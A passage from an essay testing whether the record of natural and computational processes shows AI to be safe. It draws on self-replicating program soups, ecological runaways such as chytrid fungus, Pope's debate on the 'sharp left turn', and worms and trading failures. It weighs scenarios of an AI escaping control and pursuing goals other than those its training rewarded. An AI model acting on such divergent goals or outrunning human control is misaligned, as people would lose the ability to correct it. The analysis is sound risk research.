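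500 × (1/250 + 1/249 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 3,050 tries.

The chance of needing more than 10,000 flips is about one in two million. A systematic searcher could test each position once and finish within 500 flips, but the random version is more instructive because it picks each flip blindly. It improves on pure guessing by a factor of about 10^147 just by discarding the flips that make things worse.

Both methods aim at the same 500-bit string, but they differ in how much information each try provides. A wrong guess at the whole string rules out only one of 3 × 10^150 possibilities. Changing one bit and checking whether the number of correct bits rises or falls settles the value of that position, and there are only 500 positions.

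### When feedback does not help

The second method works only because partial success is visible. A search for a cryptographic key has no such feedback, because decrypting a message from a well-designed cipher with any wrong key produces apparent nonsense, even if 499 of the key's 500 bits are correct. The score is therefore zero until the searcher finds the whole key. Flipping one bit never makes the score worse, so the procedure keeps every change and moves through the keys at random, which is no better than guessing.

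Omohundro considers this good news. He argues that people can build infrastructure today that will still constrain a future superintelligence, since even a superintelligence could not find such a key by brute force. His claim doesn't cover systems that an attacker can break in another way, such as by reading the key from a badly protected file.

Even graded feedback can fail to help. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) let small programs evolve to evaluate polynomials such as quadratics and cubics. Isolated populations, each evolved on a single hard polynomial, consistently failed, even when the researchers rewarded small improvements. Solutions to hard polynomials emerged reliably only when populations with different tasks occasionally exchanged programs, which let solutions to easier polynomials serve as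 stepping stones.

How well a directed search works therefore depends on the problem as well as the method. The "no free lunch" theorems show that any two search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges explains that optimization still works in practice because the problems people want to solve aren't a random sample of all possible problems, and things that work tend to resemble other things that work. For instance, the proteins that let us see red and green are about 96% similar, so evolution could produce one by modifying the other instead of building it from scratch.

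### What undirected computation could have tested

Past computation can have tested only a tiny fraction of all possible programs. There are about 10^903 different programs that are 3,000 bits long, a length shorter than this paragraph in ordinary computer text. If each of Lloyd's 10^120 operations had tested a different one, they would have covered one program in 10^783. The actual fraction is even smaller, because running even a short program takes many operations and nature constantly repeats itself.

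Past computation can be evidence of safety even though it has tested almost none of the possible programs. A pollster who interviews 1,000 voters learns about as much in a large country as in a small one, because the precision of a poll depends on the size of the sample, not its share of the population. Likewise, if 10^41 random programs included no dangerous ones, that would show that dangerous programs are probably rarer than about one in 10^41, however many programs there are.

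An undirected search with N independent tries will probably hit any target that requires fewer than log2 N bits of optimization power and miss any that requires many more. The limit is about 136 bits for N = 10^41 and about 399 bits for N = 10^120. The simple search with feedback hit a 500-bit target in about 3,000 tries, and it would need only about 70,000 for an 8,000-bit one. If a long undirected record contains no dangerous system, we can therefore infer that such systems are not common among random programs, but we can infer little about whether someone could find one with the help of good feedback.

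### Nature does not sample uniformly

Undirected processes are often more likely to produce some outcomes than others, but the reasoning above assumes that all outcomes are equally likely. Pointing this out is one of the best replies a defender of the argument from past computation can make.

Suppose we feed random bits to a general-purpose computer as its program. The output will not be equally likely to be any string. A million alternating zeros and ones are the output of a very short program, which we could easily hit by accident, whereas a typical string of a million coin flips has no description much shorter than itself. The length of the shortest program that produces an output x is the output's Kolmogorov complexity, K(x). The chance of generating that particular program by coin flips is 2^-K(x), so the chance of seeing x must be at least that high. The mathematician Leonid Levin proved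 that it is also not much higher. Together these results are known as the coding theorem:

2^-K(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(-K(x) + constant).

If the shortest program for a 3,000-bit string is 100 bits long, we can expect random programs to produce the string about once in 2^100 (about 10^30) runs, compared with once in 10^903 if each bit were chosen at random. A natural process that behaved like random programs would have explored simple outcomes thoroughly, even long ones.

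Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) asked in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* whether anything similar holds for real systems, most of which aren't general-purpose computers. They derived a weaker rule: the probability of an output x is at most about 2^(-aK̃(x) - b). K̃(x) estimates the complexity of x using data compression, because no general method can calculate K itself, and a and b are constants that depend on the system.

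They tested the rule on several systems, including RNA, a molecule that folds into a shape determined by its sequence of chemical letters. There are about 10^33 possible sequences of 55 letters but only about 10^13 shapes, and less than 0.1% of the shapes account for half the sequences. In a model of the body's daily clock with 15 adjustable parameters, 2% of the possible curves account for half the parameter settings. The most probable shapes and curves were simple, and the rule predicted the upper limit on their probability well.

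This phenomenon, called simplicity bias, requires many more inputs than outputs, a large number of outputs, and a simple, nonlinear rule connecting them. Dingle and colleagues also built a system from a grid of random numbers, whose rule was too complicated to meet these conditions. It strongly favored some outputs, but not the simple ones. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* (2025) lists protein structures and deep neural networks among the other systems that show simplicity bias. In *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam’s razor*, Fink derives it mathematically for networks of simple logical functions stacked in layers. However, *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* (2024) notes that researchers have yet to determine which systems will show it.

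The argument from past computation depends on a lower limit on the probability of simple outcomes. Without one, its defenders can't claim that if a simple program could be dangerous, nature would probably have produced it by now. The coding theorem provides a lower limit for general-purpose computers, but the rule that Dingle and colleagues tested provides only an upper limit. They point out that in real systems a simple output may still be very improbable. We therefore can't infer that undirected nature has already produced all the simple outcomes.

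The upper limit does carry over, at least in many systems, but it doesn't help the defender. It implies that an undirected process will very rarely produce any particular complex outcome, though complex outcomes may be common as a group because there are so many. A capable AI system is probably complex in this sense, since a full description of it would have to include much of what it learned from its training data. If so, we should expect any particular system of this kind to be absent from the undirected past, whether or not it is dangerous. We can't infer from the limit how rare such systems are as a group.

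The defender can still reply that what appears by chance doesn't have to be complex if it can become complex later. A short program that copies itself with occasional errors would be enough to start evolution, and undirected search might easily find such a program.

### Self-copying programs from random code

In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala, Evans and colleagues (2024) tested how easily this can happen. They filled a simulated "soup" with 131,072 programs, each consisting of 64 random bytes. The programs were in BFF, a version of Brainfuck, which is a programming language with only a handful of instructions. BFF programs read and write on the same strip of memory that holds their code, so they can change themselves and each other.

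The experiment repeats one step. The computer takes two programs from the soup, joins them end to end into a 128-byte strip, and runs the strip as a single program. It then cuts the strip in half and returns both halves to the soup, including any changes. There is no fitness function, so nothing scores or rewards the programs. Most random programs do nothing of interest.

In 40% of runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 epochs, or rounds of interaction. If every program took part once per round, that would be about a billion interactions, which a modern computer can easily run. The researchers detected a takeover by compressing the soup, since near-identical copies compress much more than random programs, which hardly compress at all.

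Takeovers occurred with and without random mutation, and also when the researchers replaced BFF with the machine code of the Z80, a 1970s processor. They did not occur in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction. People can write self-copying programs in SUBLEQ, but none had arisen by chance. So it isn't a general law that enough computation will produce replicators, and the choice of language matters a great deal. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts that the computer scientist John Koza had found self-replicating programs before the 2024 experiment, by random search in the language Lisp.

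A follow-up from the same research team at Google makes the result look less mysterious and more relevant. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a detector for individual replicators, so they no longer had to wait for one to take over the soup. The detector runs a program repeatedly beside random neighbors, through five generations of copies, and checks whether at least 48 of the 64 bytes stay consistent. This let them compare the soup with methods in which programs don't interact.

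| Method | Programs tested per replicator found |
|---|---|
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| The BFF soup, with programs interacting | 5 million |
| Random bytes, in proportions copied from a soup shortly before takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the number 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The first row is the most important for the argument from past computation. A 64-byte program has 512 bits, so about 10^154 such programs are possible, more than the universe could have tested even at one operation each. Yet blind sampling found a replicator after 29 million tries, so replicators are a target of only about 25 bits in this language. It would have been a mistake to conclude from the size of the space that chance could never find one. Gyges identifies the same mistake in arguments about proteins by creationists,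 who count the possible sequences and ignore the ways of reaching the ones that work.

The last row shows the effect of a little human knowledge. Adding the number 64 makes it easier for a program's reading and writing positions to line up with the two halves of the strip. With this and the extra instructions, the search was about 300 times faster than blind sampling and about 50 times faster than the soup. (Knierim and colleagues report that it was 25 times faster than the soup, but their counts of programs tested give 53.) The speedup over blind sampling means that the researchers had in effect supplied about 8 of the 25 bits.

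Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction in BFF is not an especially powerful way to search, but this holds only if the alternative is suitably tuned. When they mutated existing programs, changing each byte with a probability of 1 in 200 and making all byte values equally likely, they needed 950 million tests per replicator, far more than the soup. With the best-tuned proportions of byte values, the same process needed 1.9 million, fewer than the soup.

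A replicator can't spread unless programs interact, however good it is at copying. The researchers also canceled interactions that joined pieces of code in new combinations above a set level of complexity. Replicators still appeared, only somewhat more slowly when the limit was as low as 2, but they no longer took over. The strictest limits banned copying, so programs could only raise or lower the values of bytes. Replicators then took much longer to appear, but one still appeared within 50 million epochs in about 40% of runs. Undirected search was therefore enough to find a replicator, but whether replicators took over depended on what programs could do to one another.

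### Copying and solving problems

A self-copying program isn't yet good at anything except copying. Cicala and colleagues, also at Google, tested whether other abilities could develop alongside copying. They divided 2^19 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes each among 32 grids and gave each grid its own polynomial to compute. In every epoch, the system gave each program three test inputs. A program that computed all three answers correctly was always selected for interaction, unless the researchers had set a penalty for long running times. A program that failed had a 30% chance of being selected. Even a program that solved the problem had to carry its own instructions for copying itself.

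Over a million epochs, programs that could both copy themselves and solve polynomials emerged consistently. The earliest successful replicators needed all 32 bytes for copying. As they spread, they displaced programs that could solve problems, and the number of solved tasks fell. Later, a more compact type appeared that used a single built-in instruction to copy a whole block of memory. It needed only a few bytes, which left room for arithmetic, and the number of solved tasks began to grow.

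The researchers then removed the block-copy instruction and its close relatives from the language. The programs consistently evolved another compact way to copy themselves, an explicit loop that copied one byte at a time. The transition took much longer, and without the polynomial tasks it had not finished after ten million epochs. Feedback from the tasks changed how the programs copied themselves as well as what they could compute.

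These experiments are limited as models of the natural world. The researchers chose languages with convenient copying instructions and designed a soup in which one program can directly overwrite another. Cicala and colleagues also chose the tasks, so their system was directed from the start toward something people wanted. The replicators stayed inside a simulation and harmed nothing outside it. The experiments show that undirected computation can produce a directed process, but not how often this happens under other conditions.

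### What survives of the distinction

Undirected computation can give rise to directed optimization. In BFF, about 25 bits of luck were enough for this to happen, so a simple distinction between the two doesn't justify dismissing undirected computation as irrelevant. Yudkowsky likewise describes natural selection as an accidental process that "basically just started happening one day".

This makes the undirected past somewhat relevant again. If a short piece of code or a simple molecule could start an unstoppable process under ordinary conditions, a long and varied undirected history should have had a good chance of producing it. The absence of such a process is stronger evidence about conditions that have existed many times than about new ones, such as a worldwide network of computers that run each other's code. New conditions can change the outcome, because SUBLEQ and BFF differ only in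 their rules, but only BFF produced replicators.

Undirected computation can become directed, so anyone who argues that it is safe because it has no direction has to explain what happens when it acquires one. In the soups, the programs did almost nothing for a long time, and then copies of one program abruptly displaced most of the others. An observer who had recorded a thousand quiet epochs could not have safely assumed that the next thousand would also be quiet.

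Directed search can still find far more bits than undirected search. The number of bits an undirected search can find grows only with the logarithm of the number of tries, so multiplying the computation by a million adds only about 20 bits. A search with good feedback can keep the bits it has already found and add to them, as the 500-bit example shows. No realistic increase in raw computation makes up for this difference. The enormous number of operations in nature, which defenders of premise 1 cite, therefore matters only through its logarithm, except where those operations were part of a directed process.

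The distinction doesn't prove that directed search will find something dangerous. Gyges argues that some people who warn about AI also rely on counting when they reason that most possible minds would be hostile to us, so the one we build probably will be too. The reply, as with Wolfram's mollusc shells, is that developers don't pick systems at random. That is fair, but what developers reward may not match what they want. In the polynomial experiment, the researchers rewarded arithmetic, and for a while they got programs that could only copy themselves.

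Both sides therefore need evidence about processes with feedback, in conditions as close as possible to those of AI development. A year of machine learning is better evidence than a million years of weather. Natural selection has the longest record of any process with feedback, having run on Earth for more than three billion years.

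## What natural selection has produced

The products of natural selection are the best test of premise 2 as it applies to nature. Selection provides crude feedback. Organisms that leave more surviving offspring pass on more of their genes, and harm to anything else affects selection only if it changes the number of surviving offspring. This process has produced many things that spread by their own operation and badly damaged the life around them. The four examples below cover a wide range of mechanisms and scales.

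### Oxygen

For its first two billion years, the Earth had almost no oxygen in its air, probably no more than a hundred-thousandth of today's level. *Cyanobacteria and the Great Oxidation Event* (Schirrmeister, Gugger and Donoghue, 2015) attributes the atmosphere's rapid oxygenation to cyanobacteria, microbes that use sunlight to split water and release oxygen as waste. *The Great Oxygenation Event as a consequence of ecological dynamics* dates the change to about 2.4 billion years ago, when rust-red rocks began to form on land and minerals that oxygen destroys disappeared from river sandstones.

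Oxygen damages cells that have no defense against it. According to *Early‐Branching Cyanobacteria Grow Faster and Upregulate Superoxide Dismutase Activity*, researchers think the rise in oxygen caused large-scale extinction among anaerobes, organisms that live without oxygen. *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation* says there is little direct evidence of a mass extinction among the microbes of that time, though mass death is a reasonable inference. Ancient microbes left few fossils, so we shouldn't expect much direct evidence either way. The same review attributes two of the five largest mass extinctions, in the late Ordovician and late Devonian, to the evolution of new organisms.

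Nothing stopped oxygen from accumulating. *Microbial Diversity and Sulfur Cycling in an Early Earth Analogue* says that oxygen had reached 1 to 5% of its current level by 2.1 billion years ago and approached its current level only 500 to 600 million years ago. Some organisms evolved enzymes to cope with oxygen, and others survived where it didn't reach. The same study found far more diverse microbes in the oxygen-free part of a present-day site that resembles the early Earth than in the water there that was exposed to air.

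Cyanobacteria may have existed for several hundred million years before oxygen built up. An observer applying premise 4 during that time would have drawn the wrong conclusion from their long clean record.

### The chytrid fungus

*Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* is a chytrid fungus that infects the skin of frogs and other amphibians. *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis infection in amphibians predates first known epizootic in Costa Rica* explains that the skin thickens, the animal can't keep its water and salts in balance, and in heavy infections its heart stops. *Dynamics and genetics of a disease-driven species decline to near extinction* reports that the mountain chicken, a large Caribbean frog, lost over 85% of its population on Dominica to the fungus in less than 18 months.

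In *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity*, Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2019) combined published reports, conservation assessments and expert judgment to estimate the worldwide damage from chytrid disease. They concluded that it had contributed to the decline of at least 501 species, or 6.5% of all described amphibians. They list 90 of these as confirmed or presumed extinct in the wild, and another 124 have lost more than 90% of their numbers. A related fungus caused one of the 501 declines.

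In *Comment on “Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity”* (2020), Lambert, Womack and colleagues call the data and methods behind the count of affected species deficient and consider the number an open question. In their *Response to Comment on “Amphibian fungal panzootic”* (2020), Scheele and colleagues defend their use of expert judgment and retrospective evidence, because many species declined before anyone had identified the fungus. The exact number is uncertain, but the dispute isn't about whether the disease devastates amphibians.

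The delay in identifying the fungus matters for premise 2 because it shows that people can believe a record is clean while a runaway is under way. Declines peaked in the 1980s, one to two decades before scientists discovered the disease.

New declines have become less frequent, but nobody has found a proven way to control the disease in the wild. Of the 292 surviving species with known population trends, 60 show early signs of recovery, usually small increases in individual populations. Dry conditions kill the fungus, which protects some species with large ranges, and some hosts may have evolved resistance. Scheele and colleagues point out that people helped the fungus spread, probably from Asia, through the wildlife trade, so its success is partly due to human transport.

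### Cancers that spread

A cancer starts when cells escape the body's controls on their growth. Selection then favors the cells that divide fastest, even though they may kill the animal they all depend on. Most cancers die with their host, but a few have evolved to spread from one animal to another and grow in the new host like a graft.

Dogs have a transmissible cancer that spreads mainly through mating. *Somatic evolution and global expansion of an ancient transmissible cancer lineage* (Baez-Ortega, Gori and colleagues, 2019) estimates from the cancer's accumulated mutations that it began in a single dog in Asia 4,000 to 8,500 years ago. It has since spread worldwide. It rarely kills dogs, because their immune systems often control it, and chemotherapy usually cures it.

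Tasmanian devils have been less fortunate. They bite each other's faces when they fight and mate, and in 1996 observers first saw a facial cancer that spreads through these bites. It usually kills infected devils within about a year, and it has reduced some populations by more than 80%. Researchers found a second, separate transmissible cancer in 2014. Early models predicted that the first cancer would wipe out the species. But *A transmissible cancer shifts from emergence to endemism in Tasmanian devils* (Patton, Lawrance and colleagues, 2020) estimated from tumor genomes that each infected devil was by then infecting only about one other on average, a rate at which the disease persists without growing.

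### Humans and the large mammals

Humans are the fourth case. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reviews the loss of large animals over roughly the last 50,000 years. Of 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a ton or more, 46 had disappeared by the year 1000, including mammoths, giant ground sloths and many relatives of today's elephants and rhinoceroses. Few small mammals or plants went extinct in the same period. Most of the losses in Australia came 60,000 to 40,000 years ago, while those in the Americas began 20,000 to 15,000 years ago. Madagascar and New Zealand lost their largest animals only within about the last thousand years.

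Humans and their livestock have since largely replaced wild mammals. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that humans make up about 36% of the total mass of mammals, livestock 60%, and wild mammals, including whales, 4%.

Researchers still argue about how much of the prehistoric loss was due to hunting and how much to climate, because the last ice age ended during the same period. The case for climate is strongest in North America. Broughton and Weitzel (2018), in *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, estimated human and animal numbers in each period from the number of radiocarbon dates. If hunters were responsible, animal numbers should fall as human numbers rise. They found this pattern in three cases, while five others fit climate change better.

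Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021), in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, reanalyzed the same data with a method that better accounts for dating errors. They found that animal numbers correlated with climate but not with human numbers. Critics replied that no accurate measure of population exists for the crucial period, and Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2022) defended their result in *Reply to: Accurate population proxies do not exist*. But if the population measure is poor, the lack of a correlation doesn't rule out hunting as a cause, because random error can hide a real relationship.

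Svenning and colleagues argue against climate as the cause of the extinctions by comparing times and places. The large mammals had already survived many similar ice ages. Elephants and their relatives, for example, had lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million. Most of the lost species lived in temperate or tropical regions, and many died out when the climate was fairly stable. In places that earlier human species had never reached, well-dated extinctions always happened around or after the time modern humans arrived.

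Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014), in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing countries worldwide, but Svenning worked on both papers, so they aren't independent. Separate teams have studied Australia. van der Kaars, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Humans rather than climate the primary cause of Pleistocene megafaunal extinction*, blame people, and *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* rejects climate as the main driver after analyzing 659 fossil ages. It also estimates that the animals survived for about 13,500 years after humans arrived, which rules out a quick slaughter. Hunting could still explain a slow decline, because large animals breed slowly and even light hunting can kill them faster than they reproduce.

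Humans are probably the main cause of the prehistoric losses worldwide, although climate may explain some of them, especially in North America. Even if climate caused most of them, humans and livestock would still dominate today.

No other animal stopped the human expansion. Any slowing has happened mostly because people chose it. Svenning and colleagues cite increases since the 1960s of more than 1,800% in Europe's wolf population and more than 16,000% in its bison population, and attribute them to people's greater tolerance. Even so, about 47% of mammal species weighing 10 kilograms or more are at risk of extinction.

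### Grading the cases

To grade these cases, we have to decide whose losses count. The definition of an unrecoverable runaway refers to harm on the scale of a civilization, but frogs and other nonhuman species don't have civilizations. For them, the nearest equivalent is the permanent loss of the species or of most of its habitat.

| Case | Grade from the viewpoint of human civilization | Grade from the viewpoint of those harmed |
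|---|---|---|
| Cyanobacteria and oxygen | No harm, since people need the oxygen | Probably unrecoverable for many anaerobes |
| Chytrid fungus | Contained so far | Unrecoverable for about 90 species |
| Transmissible cancer in dogs | Contained | Contained |
| Transmissible cancers in Tasmanian devils | Contained so far | Contained so far, after severe losses |
| Humans | Not a runaway, since civilization is the result | Unrecoverable for most of the largest land mammals |

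The lowest grade, breach, does not apply well to nature because nobody set the limits. If we count the body's controls on cell growth as limits, every cancer is a breach, and millions occur each year.

At the middle grade, premise 2 is false for nature from any viewpoint. At the highest grade, it is true only if "dangerous" means dangerous to human civilization as a whole. If the word means dangerous to a single civilization, the premise is doubtful. After 1492, smallpox and other diseases from Europe killed a large part of the population of the Americas and contributed to the fall of the Aztec and Inca empires, though conquest and forced labor also did much of the damage.

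### Humans as a counterexample

People who worry about AI often cite humans as a counterexample to premise 2. Natural selection is a search process with no foresight, and it favored whatever helped genes to spread. In one lineage, this led to brains that could solve problems their ancestors had never faced, such as how to hunt a mammoth, cross an ocean and make a vaccine. Humans then came to dominate other large animals within about 50,000 years, which is roughly 1/90,000 of the Earth's history. A search process has therefore already produced a general problem-solver that nothing around it could control.

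We don't see this as a disaster because we are the problem-solver. In the AI scenario people fear, humans would be in the mammoths' position. A mammoth that could reason might have relied on premise 4, since its ancestors had lived alongside predators for millions of years and none had wiped them out.

The counterexample shows that such an outcome is possible, but not that it is likely. Its frequency depends on what we count as a trial. If each species is a trial, humans are one case among perhaps billions. If each planet's whole history of evolution is a trial, the only one we know well produced a general problem-solver, but we could hardly have observed one that didn't. Neither kind of trial corresponds neatly to a trained AI model.

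### What limits natural replicators

Defenders of the argument can reply that no product of evolution has ended life on Earth. This is true, but a runaway could be unrecoverable without ending all life. For example, it could end human civilization and leave most bacteria unharmed.

They can also point out that replicators' growth is limited. A bacterium weighs about 10^-15 kilograms. If it and its descendants divided every 20 minutes, their combined mass would exceed the Earth's after 133 doublings, or a little over 44 hours. Bacteria run out of food long before that, and other organisms compete with them or eat them.

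Parasites are also limited by the death of their hosts. In a simple model, the average number of new infections that each infected animal causes is

R = βN / d,

where N is the number of hosts in a given area, β measures how easily the infection spreads between them, and d is the rate at which infected animals die or recover. The disease dies out once R stays below 1. If it kills enough hosts to push N below d/β, it will tend to disappear before it kills the last one.

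This protection fails in some of the cases above. The chytrid fungus survives in the environment and in species that tolerate it, so it can keep infecting a rare frog species however few frogs are left. Devils still seek each other out to mate when their numbers fall, so their rate of contact doesn't fall in proportion. This is why the early models predicted extinction.

Humans have escaped several limits by solving problems. When people ran short of one prey species, they could hunt another, and later they learned to farm. When muscle and firewood supplied too little energy, they burned coal. Food and energy are still limited, but such limits constrain a bacterium much more than they constrain something that can look for a way around them.

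The limits also depend partly on how long organisms have lived together. Svenning and colleagues find that extinctions were more moderate in Africa and southern Asia, where large animals had long lived alongside humans and their relatives, and most severe where modern humans were the first to arrive. Scheele and colleagues report no amphibian declines from the chytrid fungus in Asia, where it probably originated, but caution that researchers know less about amphibians there. The newer contagious cancers in Tasmanian devils are deadly, whereas the old one in dogs is mild, perhaps because a deadly cancer would not have lasted for thousands of years.

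In all these cases, the worst harm came when organisms met something they had no history with. This supports Wolfram's point that people had billions of years to adapt to nature, whereas AIs are new. The relative peace of a long-established ecosystem is therefore weak evidence that a newcomer will be safe.

### Pope's case against the analogy

Another reply is that evolution is too different from AI training for the human case to be a warning. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, developed this reply in detail. A "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly expand across many fields and the methods that kept it safe stop working. Those who expect one often cite the sudden rise of humans. Pope argues as follows:

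1. Evolution runs two processes, one inside the other. The outer process changes genes slightly in each generation, and the inner process is the learning that each brain does during its lifetime.
2. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. In most animals, death erases what it has learned, and evolution has to start again from the genes.
3. Human culture lets some of this learning survive. Even if only one part in 10,000 passes to the next generation, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do.
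4. Humans therefore took off because culture removed a bottleneck. Their brains had been improving smoothly and didn't need to become suddenly better.
5. AI developers have no comparable bottleneck. They put most of their computing power into one large training run, not into millions of small learners that they then delete.
6. The mechanism behind the human takeoff is therefore absent from AI development, and evolution provides no evidence about whether AI will take off in the same way.

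Pope says that to reproduce the human takeoff, a developer would have to deliberately build an inner learner whose objective makes no reference to human values, give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. He thinks no sane developer would do this.

The factor of 100,000 is rough because Pope treats a generation of evolution as a single update, though selection acts on many genes in many animals at once, and because he assumes the figure of one part in 10,000. But the essay's argument depends only on the difference being very large, which is plausible given how fast human history has moved compared with genetic change.

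A harder problem is that we may not understand the mechanism as well as Pope supposes. Many animals pass on some of what they have learned, for instance when the young imitate their parents. If this was already happening before humans, the crucial change may have been something else, such as language or a store of ideas that spread and improved from person to person. On this view, culture was a new search process that ran on brains, and since we don't know what it took to start that process, we can't be sure that AI development lacks the necessary ingredient.

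*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope's three conditions are much too strict. An inner learner could be dangerous even if nobody built it deliberately, and its advantage wouldn't have to be a factor of billions. The response adds that most of us would feel somewhat reassured about AI if human abilities had grown gradually over millions of years and people consciously tried to leave as many descendants as possible, so observing the opposite should worry us at least a little. This is a good reason to reject "no evidence", but it doesn't show how strong the evidence is, and Pope's disanalogies may make it quite weak.

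Pope accepts that AI could still advance very quickly if AIs did AI research or gathered their own training data. He expects a smaller jump than the human one, with more opportunity to experiment along the way. The response argues that both routes closely resemble culture, because one generation's output improves the training of the next, and that many fast AI researchers working in parallel could speed up progress by orders of magnitude. Pope would reply that developers already use most of what earlier models can pass on. This is only partly true, because a language model that works something out in one conversation usually can't use it in the next unless someone has added a form of memory. A bottleneck like the one in step 2 therefore does exist.

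They also disagree about what human goals show about trained systems. Selection favored reproduction, yet people use contraception, which some take as a sign that a trained system may not pursue what its training rewarded. Pope answers that each person's brain learns afresh, so ancient and modern humans are more like two separate training runs than one trained system moved to a new environment. The response accepts this but argues that it is not reassuring, because it makes a system's goals depend heavily on the details of its training, which developers keep changing.

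### Using the record consistently

Pope's argument is an objection to premise 3, that past and future computation are relevantly similar. It doesn't defend premise 2, because it explains why human abilities grew so quickly and why AI's may not grow in the same way, but humans still displaced the other large mammals. It also weakens any reassurance from evolution as much as any warning. If natural selection is too unlike AI training for the fate of the mammoths to matter, the billions of years in which selection produced nothing that ended life don't matter either.

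Defenders of the argument from past computation can't count the long periods when natural selection produced nothing dangerous and leave out the runaway processes it produced. Its full record counts against them, because it includes many runaway processes that were contained and at least one general problem-solver that permanently harmed much of the life around it. That record doesn't show how probable a similar outcome is for AI, and it doesn't make one inevitable. Defenders could exclude natural selection, but they would then lose the longest record of directed search and have to rely on a few decades of computers.

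## The record of ordinary software

Computers have mostly run ordinary programs, which don't learn from experience. None of these programs has caused an unrecoverable runaway, so premise 2 is true of them at the highest grade. We can test it at the lower grades by looking at two computer worms and two automated trading failures that investigators have described in detail.

### Two worms

On November 2, 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a self-copying program on the internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers. The US General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, described the incident in *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989). The program was the first of its kind to spread over a network without help from users. It got in through software flaws and weak passwords, and slowed computers by copying itself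 repeatedly. The first reports came at 9 p.m. Eastern time, and by early morning it had infected thousands of machines.

Nobody knows exactly how many machines the worm infected. Newspapers said 6,000, apparently because someone at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that it had infected 10% of the machines there, and others applied that share to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who questioned users put the number at 1,000 to 3,000 and the cost at $100,000 to $10 million. University experts published fixes by late the next night and had removed the worm from most sites within two days. It destroyed no files, but GAO cites computer experts who thought a slightly different version could have erased files or stayed hidden for weeks.

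The Slammer worm, which appeared on January 25, 2003, was much faster. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, measured its growth from the traffic it sent to unused internet addresses. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second. At that rate, it would grow about 130-fold in a minute. The worm sent copies of itself to random addresses, and a simple model of this kind of spread is

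dI/dt = kI(1 − I/N),

where I is the number of infected machines, N is the number of vulnerable machines, and k is the rate at which one copy infects others at the start. Growth is exponential while I is small. As I approaches N, most copies go to machines that are already infected or immune, and growth stops.

Slammer followed this curve at first, but its spread slowed as its own traffic clogged the network. It still infected over 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes, and at least 75,000 in total. It contained no instructions to do damage, but the traffic led to canceled flights and cash machine failures. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), by the same researchers, adds that the worm disrupted the data-entry terminals of an emergency call center in Bellevue, Washington.

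Many administrators blocked the worm's traffic within an hour. This relieved the network, but by then the worm had infected almost every machine it could. Microsoft had published a patch six months earlier, so only machines whose owners hadn't installed it were vulnerable. The worm was only 376 bytes long, which shows that a harmful replicator doesn't need much computation.

### Two trading failures

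On May 6, 2010, an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts based on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' share prices. Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the US futures regulator, the CFTC, valued the contracts at over $4 billion in a statement, *Crash Cart* (2010). According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Its own sales could therefore lead it to sell faster. When other traders quickly resold the contracts they had bought, trading volume rose, and the program increased its selling rate.

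*Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010) describes what investigators at two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, found. Orders to buy fell from about 100,000 contracts that morning to 15,000 by 2:40 p.m., then to about 1,000 within the next few minutes. The price dropped 5% in five minutes. Trading firms then pulled back from the stock market too, some because they had reached their own risk limits and others because they couldn't tell whether the prices were real. With so few buyers left, hundreds of stocks and funds fell to a penny or less.

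The recovery began when an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds at 2:45:28, after which prices stabilized, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The selling program kept running until 2:51, as prices rose. Most prices were back to normal by the end of the day, and the event became known as the Flash Crash. US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing deceptive orders in the same market that day, so the large sale may not have been the only cause.

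The failure at Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, had a simpler cause. The SEC's order against the company, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes it as follows:

1. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight servers.
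2. That server still contained an old routine, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched the old routine on.
3. The old routine was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares for the customer. But in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted the shares, and nobody had tested the routine since.
4. On August 1, customers' orders activated the routine on the eighth server, and it sent orders without stopping.

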